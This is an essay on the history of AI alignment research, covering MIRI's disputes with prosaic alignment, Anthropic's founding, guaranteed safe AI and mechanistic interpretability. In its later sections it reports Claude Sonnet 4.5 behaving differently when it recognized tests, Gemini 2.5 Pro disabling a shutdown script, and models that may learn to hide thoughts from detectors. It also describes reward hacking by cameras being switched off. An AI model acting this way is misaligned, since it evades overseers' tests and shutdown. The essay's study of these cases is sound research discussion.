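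Amodei and Steinhardt found this implausible. The AI would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile at all, so they thought it strange that anyone would give it such a crude goal. They also thought that an AI unable to cope with changing circumstances would break down long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can notice a false belief when its predictions fail, but no observation would show it that it has the wrong goal.

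He wanted something close to mathematical proof for the part of an AI that rewrites the AI, because even a small risk of error at each rewrite would add up. But he accepted statistical learning in other parts, such as a vision system, and thought existing formal logic was a poor fit for the outside world, so the two sides were closer than a choice between proofs and statistics suggests.

A summary that MIRI (2014) published with every participant's approval lists further disagreements, among them these:

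| Question | MIRI's critics | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Can the hardest problems wait until better AI can help with them? | Karnofsky: yes | There may be no time, and AI that is so helpful may not be safe |
| Can people see what a question-answering AI is doing inside? | Amodei and Steinhardt: it should not be too hard | Programs are often opaque at first and only partly understood later |
| What do academics need before they can start work? | Amodei and Steinhardt: a description in plain English | A problem so precise that it is already 50% or 80% solved |
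| Is it easy to rally people behind safety? | Karnofsky and Amodei: relatively easy | No |

Two later agendas are recognizable in the critics' answers. Karnofsky's proposal resembles the plan to have AI solve alignment, and the second answer assumes that something like interpretability will succeed. Both appeared as replies to Yudkowsky before anyone built an organization around them, as Collins would expect, though people could have reached the same ideas without an opponent.

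The social ties fit Collins's theory too. MIRI described its critics as fellow members of the effective altruism community. Paul Christiano, who later named prosaic alignment, was then developing a theory of probability and logic that came out of a MIRI workshop. But nearly everyone who worried about advanced AI in 2013 had such ties, so this part of the prediction was almost certain to hold.

Language models cannot have caused the disagreement, but earlier progress in machine learning may have contributed to it, since Amodei took his main example from computer vision. He asked whether Yudkowsky would trust a vision system built by Google.

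### Two manifestos of 2016

In *01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (2014), Steinhardt suggested trying to interest more researchers by talking about harm from badly engineered systems, which people increasingly relied on. Muehlhauser had already drafted an article along these lines, but he said that some people were not excited about the framing.

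Two years later, Steinhardt and Amodei used a similar framing with four co-authors, including Christiano and Chris Olah. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They described five problems with the help of an imaginary cleaning robot:

- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
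- Reward hacking: it gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- Scalable oversight: it cannot ask its owners about every object it might throw away.
- Safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean offices and does something dangerous in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues objected more to how people discussed AI risk than to a rival school of research. They wrote that people could discuss accidents without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. They credited MIRI with studying some of the same problems "at a more philosophical level", noted that it had not focused much on modern machine learning, and contrasted this with their own experimental approach. They did not argue that MIRI was wrong, and they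 thanked Jessica Taylor, one of its researchers, for helpful discussions.

The robot that switches off its cameras and the AI that manufactures smiles both satisfy the letter of their goals while defeating their purpose. Amodei and Steinhardt had called this kind of failure implausible, but they were now studying a modest version of it in systems weak enough to experiment on. The presentation had changed more than the problem, and Frickel and Gross would look for such a change in a movement about to gain followers. Machine learning had changed too. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites the growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, as one reason these problems were becoming urgent.

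Christiano challenged MIRI's position more directly in November 2016. He thought people had a better than 10% chance of building prosaic AI, which would match human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. If prosaic AI was possible, he saw a significant chance of roughly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. His example of the danger was a company run entirely by an AI trained to maximize profit. It might outcompete human firms and then manipulate governments, and its shareholders would have no reliable way to make it pursue what they really wanted.

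He argued that researchers could start on this problem at once, because knowing the missing details would not help them much. Even if advanced AI needed some new idea, it would probably use many of the same techniques. He acknowledged that some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought aligning prosaic AI was probably impossible without a far deeper understanding of intelligence. He replied that impossibility is very hard to show, and that strong evidence of it would be valuable because it would show governments and companies that they had to coordinate.

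Christiano thus defined his agenda partly against MIRI's, but he used MIRI's objection as a reason to do the research. MIRI's own work also spanned the two agendas. In the same year, Taylor and colleagues at MIRI (2016) set out eight areas of alignment research for advanced machine learning, citing Christiano. They insisted that a useful technique must still work on systems much more capable than those of the time. MIRI divided its time between this programme and its older one, which had just produced what MIRI considered a major result, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted.

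Five years later, the alignment researcher adamShimi (2021) gave an account very close to Collins's in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*. He recalled that MIRI had been almost the whole field in 2014, so anyone who wanted to run experiments had to push against it. He expected that this had led many applied researchers to present themselves as an alternative to MIRI. In his view, applied researchers had far more staff, publications and prestige than conceptual researchers by 2021, but some still argued as if they were the underdogs.

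adamShimi's claim that other researchers had defined their work against MIRI's was a guess about their motives. adamShimi also gave a less combative explanation for the growth of applied work, which was that it used skills universities teach and machine-learning conferences would publish it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that MIRI had turned to other kinds of research mainly because it expected advanced AI sooner. It still considered agent foundations useful but feared there might not be time to finish. Both accounts could be right, since Bensinger was explaining MIRI's choices and adamShimi was explaining those of other researchers.

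### The conversations of late 2021

The fullest record of the dispute is a series of chats and emails that MIRI (2021) published with little editing. Yudkowsky debated Christiano (who by then led ARC), Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and others. In the first conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky exchanged messages on Discord while Nate Soares of MIRI moderated.

Shah summarized Yudkowsky's case in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), which called the two camps optimists and pessimists. Yudkowsky expected developers to keep improving AI until it reached human level. Then either it would destroy the world, or its makers would use it to do something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building one that would. He thought any AI capable of such an act would be extremely dangerous itself, because the abilities that let a system achieve difficult goals also let it remove obstacles, including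 people.

Ngo doubted that such abstract reasoning could be relied on so heavily. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky held that ideas such as self-improvement and the pursuit of goals are useful for describing real systems. Ngo thought they were either wrong or much messier in practice than Yudkowsky believed.

Christiano's main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about speed. He expected AI to transform the world gradually, with many weaker systems appearing before the most dangerous ones, so researchers could learn from smaller failures. Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change, after which the lessons from weak systems might not apply. This had been a crux for him since at least 2013, when he told Steinhardt that he would be much more hopeful if AI disasters were going to grow in size gradually. According to a summary by MIRI (2021), the two men tried to find predictions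 about the near future on which they differed, and they discussed EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play video games with unusually little practice.

Yudkowsky had another long-standing objection to Christiano's plans. He argued that training a system to do something produces one that mostly does it but has odd exceptions, and that these exceptions could build up if developers used such systems as parts of larger ones. Christiano hoped that each system, once aligned, could help supervise a slightly stronger successor.

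The closing discussion, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), examined why an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its good behaviour. The AI that manufactures smiles would be an extreme example. GPT-3 had appeared between the two debates, but Yudkowsky's basic argument had barely changed. His opponents could now experiment on language models, but this persuaded neither side about systems that did not yet exist. A year later, Christiano had a similar debate with Gabriel Alfour of the company Conjecture, who argued that competition between developers left too little time for an unusually hard problem.

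MIRI and its opponents disagreed about whether humanity would survive, yet MIRI hosted them, published their arguments at length and asked them for corrections. Collins's theory allows for opponents who know each other well, but it explains their courtesy less easily, because he expects thinkers the field has passed over to be most bitter toward successful people close to them.

### MIRI leaves the contest

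In 2017 MIRI hired software engineers, preferring those with machine learning experience, to pursue new approaches in its second research programme (MIRI 2017). In December 2020 Soares reported that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. ChatGPT was released two years later, so it cannot have been the reason they gave up.

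Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive, explained the organization's change of strategy by citing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. He was also surprised by how reasonably the public and politicians responded to warnings about extinction. An article by Yudkowsky in TIME had been the magazine's most-read page for a week. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to stop frontier AI development. Its communications strategy, published separately (MIRI, 2024), aimed to persuade the major powers to shut that development down worldwide.

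One staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater long-term advantage and that technical evidence would persuade regulators and AI companies better than philosophical arguments. A member of MIRI's communications team commented on a forum post by Roko that some alignment research continued, though much less than before.

Collins expects researchers whose position is losing support to ally with their rivals. Agent foundations researchers had lost their main employer, but MIRI turned to a different audience instead of allying with prosaic researchers. It was not running out of money either, as it had reserves for about two years (MIRI 2024). MIRI's explanation, that new evidence had changed which plan seemed least hopeless, fits the dates and the finances better than Collins's theory.

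But the evidence did not improve MIRI's opinion of its rivals. Bourgon wrote that most of the field worked on questions unrelated to the central difficulties or assumed those difficulties away. Prosaic researchers saw the same language models as a chance to test their methods at last. People on both sides still chose what to do based on their earlier beliefs about alignment, though the new models affected how urgently they acted.

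In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that engineers grow modern AI through training, without designing or understanding the result. In their view, training therefore produces preferences that nobody chose, and a superhuman AI with such preferences would defeat humanity in any conflict. They compared AI companies' alignment plans to alchemy, rejected the hope that AI could solve alignment for its makers, and called for an international halt.

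Yudkowsky was already saying in 2013 that civilization was not dealing with the problem and probably would not. His pessimism came before MIRI lost its central place, so the loss cannot have caused it, even if it made his language harsher. A reader of Collins might otherwise see the bitterness of people whom the field has left behind, since Yudkowsky had the early connections and his targets included a company led by one of his critics from 2013.

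### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Anthropic's founders published no comparable manifesto against their former employer. OpenAI did not mention a quarrel in December 2020, when it announced that Amodei had resigned and that he and a few colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Anthropic did not mention one either in May 2021, when it announced $124 million in funding and said it would make AI systems more reliable, interpretable and steerable.

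Amodei gave fuller explanations for leaving OpenAI after Anthropic had become its competitor. In 2023 he told Fortune that his group had believed models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scaling also needed work on alignment and safety. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

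Amodei's own account suggests that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over strategy, meaning how carefully a company should develop and release powerful models, and over control, because people who disagree about strategy have to decide whose view will prevail. The two are hard to separate. The founders would have had less reason to leave if they had fully trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle safety, or if they had been able to overrule them. A split over research methods is the least convincing explanation, since the founders had helped to build GPT-3 and continued to train and study large language models at Anthropic, where Olah also continued his interpretability research.

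The split resembles Collins's account of successful groups. OpenAI had attracted Microsoft's money and produced the most impressive language model of its time. Investors were ready to back a second, similar company, whose founders could do better as leaders than as dissenting employees. The founders of the two companies also had ties that predated the split. Amodei and Olah had written *Concrete Problems* with John Schulman of OpenAI, and the paper's acknowledgements include OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman alongside Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic.

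The split happened when it did partly because GPT-3 made a new company of this kind worth founding. But both sides had concluded from GPT-3 that larger models would be more capable, so language models do not explain why the two sides divided.

The private motives for the departure are still unknown. OpenAI had a reason to make it sound friendly, and Amodei later had a reason to make it sound principled. Letters or messages from 2020 would be better evidence than either company's public statements. Some departures are even less well documented. Christiano also left OpenAI, where he had run the language model alignment team, and Filan (2021) introduced him in an interview soon afterwards as a researcher at ARC. His move could reflect a disagreement, a wish for independence or both.

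Any test that relies on founding documents is biased, because people have more reason to write a manifesto when they want to refute somebody than when they quietly change jobs. The surviving texts therefore make opposition look more common than it was. RLHF, for example, became part of the ordinary work of the hundreds of people who adjust commercial models, who have never published a joint statement of what they reject.

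### The guaranteed safe AI coalition

In May 2024 David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which brought together several plans for AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. They proposed that every such system should have three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
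- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a calculated limit on the risk, that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is accurate.

For example, a verifier might show that a program controlling a power grid will keep the voltage within a safe range whatever the demand, as long as the model of the grid is right. Modeling a power grid is difficult enough, and critics doubt that anyone could write down a reliable model of human society or a complete definition of harm. Dalrymple and his co-authors acknowledged these difficulties, suggested ways to make progress, and argued that the main alternative approaches to safety were inadequate.

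The coalition therefore had opponents, as Collins would expect. But it is a poor example of weak positions uniting. It was well funded, and its members included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute. There is also no sign that the members had been rivals who had to set aside their differences.

One weakness of their ideas was that formal verification, the use of proof to check software, had little place in a field that mostly studied neural networks. Amodei and colleagues had praised its success with a system that prevents aircraft collisions, but had added that it was often not feasible for modern machine learning. The coalition's members may have gained visibility by presenting scattered projects as one agenda, whether or not anyone had lost money or posts.

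They agreed on what an AI developer should be able to show, but much less on how to show it. The paper allows for this by ranking ways of building each part from weak to strong, so researchers with different methods could all count as members of the coalition. Their agreement on the aim explains the coalition better than Collins's theory of declining schools does.

Language models probably mattered more here than in the earlier disputes. Bengio turned to safety in 2023 after ChatGPT made him expect human-level AI much sooner. Capable models also made the coalition's plan less impractical, because AI might help write the world models and proofs. The coalition hoped for proof, as MIRI had in 2013, but its plan depends on a mathematical description of the outside world. Yudkowsky had wanted to prove things about how an AI reasons, and he had told Amodei and Steinhardt that he was not trying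 to describe the outside world in logic and prove theorems about it.

### A third party rejects both sides

Collins expects a dispute between two camps to attract someone who rejects both or mediates between them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took such a position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They opposed both utopian and dystopian visions of AI because each treats it as something like a separate species. They used "normal" to mean that AI would resemble electricity or the internet, which also transformed society.

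Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument was that AI systems do good or harm when people use them, and that organizations adopt new technology slowly, so institutions have many chances to shape the results after a new ability appears. They concluded that society should worry less about how fast AI improves and more about how people deploy it, even if AI begins to improve itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) admitted in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They added "normal" to offer an alternative to the superintelligence worldview, which they thought dominated the debate. This explanation is unusually direct evidence of opposition. They also considered their central claim so weak that many readers found it almost tautological. Yet the essay quickly became the most influential thing either had written. Much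 as Collins would predict, a modest claim won far more attention when they presented it as a challenge to a famous position.

Critics and journalists soon treated the essay as one side of a debate. Prospect set it against the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suggested that the essay was popular mainly because people wanted it to be true, and argued that better governance and progress on alignment were urgent.

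In November 2026, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford joined the two in writing *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). Its chart has one axis for how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and another for how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. The three placed many AI chief executives in the quadrant of people who take only the power seriously. They also put some of the industry's strongest critics there, because those critics concentrate on slowing the technology itself. This description fits MIRI, so on their chart Yudkowsky and the companies he opposes share a worldview.

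In the opposite quadrant, people take only the obstacles seriously. They treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues illustrated the difference with medicine. One camp predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agreed that trials take years but wanted to ask how to make them faster. They called for making society more resilient to AI's dangers, with alignment as one defence among several.

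MIRI could object that this position assumes what is in dispute. If an AI could outwit its makers, it might cause a catastrophe inside the company that built it before any hospital or government decided whether to adopt it, so slow adoption would not protect anyone. Kapoor and colleagues can answer that self-improvement has practical limits and that developers should test for it. In the team's first experiments, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The team plans to repeat the tests with better models, so this part of its case could change quickly.

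Advances in language models explain little about the origin of this position. Its proponents expected AI to keep improving rapidly and designed their argument to hold if it did, so impressive new models could not easily confirm or refute it. A better test would be evidence about how fast organizations adopt AI and how much harm it can do before they adopt it.

Shared networks are less visible here than in the earlier disputes. Bommasani had already written with Kapoor and Narayanan about openly available AI models, according to the list of his publications on Stanford HAI's page *Rishi Bommasani*. Percy Liang, another co-author, had supervised Bommasani's doctorate and, some years earlier, Steinhardt's. Liang is therefore one link to the group that argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, but most of the third party's ties are to people in universities and technology policy rather than at MIRI or OpenAI.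 Its arguments are also mainly about institutions, so it competes with alignment researchers more for the attention of governments and the public than for a place in their own debates.

In the same article, Kapoor and colleagues announced a nonprofit research organization, STABL, and said they wanted to make room for others in their quadrant. They acknowledged that some organizations were already in it but thought it less crowded than the other quadrants. This resembles the search for an unoccupied position that Collins describes, though by his standard the position becomes a school only if people other than its founders carry it on.

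## A single agenda followed over time: mechanistic interpretability

Founding documents record what people believed when they wrote them. Finding out whether later results changed anyone's mind requires following an agenda for several years. Mechanistic interpretability is a good case because, in less than six years, its researchers published a founding essay, a popular method, tests in which that method did badly, and their reasons for taking different directions. The agenda's social position could also explain much of this history, since it had a famous founder, a rich company behind it and many eager recruits.

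### The Circuits essay

In March 2020, Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying neural networks as biologists study cells. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, compared their pictures of networks to the views through early microscopes, and made three claims:

- Features: the basic units of a network are features, which are neurons or combinations of neurons that respond to something recognizable, such as a curve or a floppy ear.
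- Circuits: the connections between features form circuits, and a person can read what a circuit does from the strengths of its connections.
- Universality: similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its three claims speculative and admitted that its evidence for universality was anecdotal. It cited the biologist Theodor Schwann as a precedent, since he made three claims about cells in 1839 and was badly wrong about the third.

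Olah and colleagues' best evidence came from neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, a network that recognizes images. They checked these neurons in seven ways. For example, they rotated an image until one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. They also built a replacement by setting the connection strengths by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is good evidence about those neurons, but it leaves open whether anyone could explain a whole network the same way. The essay described the main obstacle, a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks save space by spreading each feature over several neurons, which they called superposition.

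Olah and colleagues set their work apart from most earlier interpretability research, which looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. Citing Kuhn, they called interpretability pre-paradigmatic because its researchers had no shared way to judge results. Some wanted benchmarks, and others wanted to test explanations on users. Olah and colleagues preferred the standards of natural science, which meant making falsifiable claims about small parts of a network.

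So the founders defined their agenda partly by opposition, as Collins expects, but they also had results and an online group that anyone could join. In a forum post also titled *Zoom In*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger recommended the essay for making concrete, testable claims "upon which you might actually be able to build a field".

### How the word "mechanistic" spread

Olah says he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's decision and were losing credibility at the time. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces what happened to the name after Olah and others moved to Anthropic and turned from images to language models. Anthropic's researchers compared their work to recovering readable source code from a finished program. One of their early discoveries was the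 induction head, a component that helps a model continue the sequence "ABABA" by finding an earlier A and looking at what followed it.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the approach was new in image research but not in language research. Language-processing researchers had been analysing neurons and internal representations since about 2016 and had held a popular workshop on this since 2018. The newcomers often knew little of this work, and many had entered the field from outside because they feared that language models could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed formal publication in case it sped up AI development.

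When mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at academic conferences, language-processing researchers complained that they were reinventing old methods. One of them, Yonatan Belinkov, wrote that a 2023 paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Dan Hendrycks, who later became a leading critic of mechanistic interpretability, co-wrote that paper.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. In the strictest sense, it describes research that finds the causal steps inside a network between input and output. More loosely, it describes any study of a network's internals. It can also mean whatever the community around Olah and the AI safety forums produces, or simply all interpretability research. As an example of the third use, they pointed to a 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. He classed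 activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper to which he credited it. (Activation patching means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes.)

They attributed the spread of the name largely to money and recruits. Effective altruist charities had given millions of dollars in grants, and students were asking to work on the subject. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients," they wrote. Established researchers therefore had good reason to adopt a label they had once resented.

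Saphra and Wiegreffe belonged to the older community, and they sorted papers into communities by the authors' networks and backgrounds, so they were likely to find that networks mattered. But the dates of the earlier papers support their complaint. Social position explains much of the credit newcomers received for partly familiar methods, but not all of it, since Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that induction heads excited language-processing researchers too.

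The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the newcomers' usual defence that their detailed accounts of mechanisms revealed more about how models behave. Nanda had already conceded at a 2023 panel that his community was neglecting the specialist venues for interpreting language models. His team at DeepMind later adopted a broad definition of mechanistic interpretability as any use of a model's internals to explain its behaviour, and dismissed the question of labels as unimportant.

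By January 2025 the field looked fairly united. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and many other institutions. The agenda had spread far beyond where it began, as Griffith and Mullins would expect of a successful specialty.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Superposition was still the main technical problem. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described solving it as the foundation for the agenda's larger hopes. That year two groups, one at Anthropic, reported promising results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which represent a network's internal activity as a few active features.

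As a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that turns this list into a much longer one, in which nearly every number is zero. Each place in the longer list stands for a feature, which is active when its number isn't zero. When the text is about baseball, one active feature might stand for baseball and another for the past tense. The SAE then approximately reconstructs the original numbers from the few active features.

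Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here x is the original activity, x̂ is the reconstruction, and ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features in the long list z. The first term penalizes an inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers don't specify the SAE's features in advance. People or another language model name each feature based on the texts that activate it. Researchers can also steer the model by turning a feature up, for example to make the model write about baseball.

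SAEs were attractive because, if they worked, researchers could get a list of a model's concepts without having to guess them first. The method also gave researchers plenty to work on, because they could measure how accurately an SAE reconstructed the model's activity with a given number of features, then publish a design that did better. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups from 2024 and observe that work from Anthropic often sets the community's direction. They add that language-processing researchers had been studying sparse representations since at least 2018.

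DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and later regretted how it had measured progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recalled that six months of work after Anthropic's 2023 paper had taught it little about whether SAEs could make any activity interpretable. It had improved the reconstructions without knowing how good they had to be. This is close to what Wentworth means by searching under the streetlight, although the team was working on a problem that the founders had identified as central.

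### Tests against simpler methods

Three groups reported disappointing test results in the first three months of 2025. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering models and detecting concepts, using 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma models. For steering, another language model judged whether the steered model's text included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that did not.

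| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE with existing feature names | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE with features chosen from labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
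| Counting words | Not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means is about as simple as such a method can be. It takes the model's average activity on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. Wu and colleagues were promoting their own method, but ordinary prompting beat that too.

Using labelled examples to choose features raised the SAEs' poor detection score to 0.917, so the original score was low largely because the features were badly named. But counting words scored almost as well, and choosing features this way did not improve steering.

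In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. One task was to recognize whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They asked whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five standard kinds of probe. Across 113 tasks, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe 14 times, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs brought no overall gain even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, conditions in which the team had expected them to help.

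The team included Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had helped develop SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until someone tried harder to find a good simple alternative. The team had "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes their result more persuasive than it would have been from a rival school.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported that SAEs were also worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from the training examples. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

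*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reproduce a network's activity fairly well while identifying the wrong features. This undermines reconstruction accuracy, the measure that had guided much of the earlier work.

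Jørgensen and Hansen partly defended SAEs in May 2026. They named features using tags that users had put on posts about subjects such as cooking and law. With better names, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. But their procedure kept only features that scored well for steering and closely matched a tag, so the result shows that some SAE features work well, not that an SAE has a good feature for every concept a user might want. They also questioned whether prompting was a fair comparison, since developers train models to follow instructions.

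*Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, reconciled the good and bad results by separating two uses of SAEs. SAEs may be poor tools for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, but good ones for discovering concepts they had not thought of. DeepMind's team reached much the same view, and credited SAEs with revealing, for example, that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. Tests on known concepts could not have shown that SAEs are useful for discovery, so the bad results justify using SAEs less widely, but not abandoning them.

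### Hendrycks's objection

In April 2025 Dario Amodei argued for more interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* and hoped for something like a brain scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, replied a month later with Hiscott in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule. An advanced model takes up terabytes, and they reasoned that if a paragraph could explain its behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie.

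Hendrycks and Hiscott listed methods that had disappointed researchers over more than a decade. DeepMind had needed months to analyse how its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model did one task, and the components it found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the field had received attention because of how Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers felt about it, and that funders should give it less attention.

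The list of evidence includes saliency maps, even though Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distance his work from them. The emailed version of the article also stated that DeepMind was giving mechanistic interpretability as a whole a lower priority, while the version published on the AI Frontiers website more accurately mentions only SAEs. The argument about size is better, but it applies to explaining an entire model, not to finding the cause of one dangerous behaviour.

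Hendrycks also had an alternative to promote, representation engineering, which he had helped to develop. It studies patterns across many neurons without first explaining the neurons themselves. Wu and colleagues had tested one of its techniques, linear artificial tomography, and it scored 0.127 for steering, slightly below SAEs. So the evidence against SAEs did not automatically favour Hendrycks's approach. Both approaches look for meaningful directions in a model's activity, and Collins would expect a bitter quarrel between supporters of such similar methods.

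In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of *AxBench*, answered skeptics in general. He disputed the claim that interpretability had produced no major innovations, arguing that induction heads had inspired better language model designs and that a 2013 study of what image networks detect had led to a record-setting classifier. These examples show that interpretability can improve AI, but not that it can make AI safer, which is mainly what Hendrycks had asked about.

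### DeepMind turns pragmatic

Nanda had changed his mind gradually. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully, but that identifying most of a model's concepts most of the time could still be useful alongside other safety methods. Around 1 December, his team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It would instead work on problems that mattered for the safety of very capable AI, use the simplest method that worked, and check its progress on practical tasks.

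Nanda's main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the announcement, came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well throughout a set of alignment tests, apparently because it could recognize them as tests. When a team under Jack Lindsey subtracted from the model's activity a direction associated with being tested, the model behaved badly in about 8% of cases. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs had done no better. DeepMind's team acknowledged that the subtraction might have caused some of the bad behaviour, but thought this unlikely.

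The team could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script to finish some maths problems, the researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. Once they made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

The team's two other reasons were that models now showed behaviour worth investigating, such as deception, and that full understanding still seemed very far away. SAEs left errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and networks often compensated when researchers disabled a part, which made experiments hard to interpret. The team answered "Maybe?" to the question "Aren't you just giving up?" and added that it had given up only one way of making advanced AI safe.

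Four days later, an OpenAI researcher defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The researcher compared full understanding to a debugger, which shows a programmer mistaken assumptions that trial and error would miss. Advanced AI will probably differ from current models, and if people know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working or to give warning before it fails.

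The researcher also reported progress. In 2022, a circuit for one simple language task needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's newer circuits explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, OpenAI had trained its models to have few connections, whereas the earlier team had studied an existing model. The researcher admitted that this complicated the comparison and that the technique itself could not scale to the largest models. Every existing method still scored zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

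One commenter objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model, and asked how the goal would differ from pragmatic interpretability if it shrank to answering particular questions with reasonable confidence. Another thought a more lasting difference was that a deeper understanding might be harder to fool. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts, the model may learn to hide them.

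DeepMind's announcement drew criticism from opposing sides. A commenter named Richard, apparently Ngo, argued that demanding a practical payoff within ten years steers people away from major discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton predicting the uses of mechanics. Another commenter was evidently Hendrycks, since he linked to the article as his own earlier criticism. He thanked Nanda for changing course openly, then blamed the community for "genius worship" of Olah and called the outcome foreseeable. Both critics had made similar arguments before the SAE tests.

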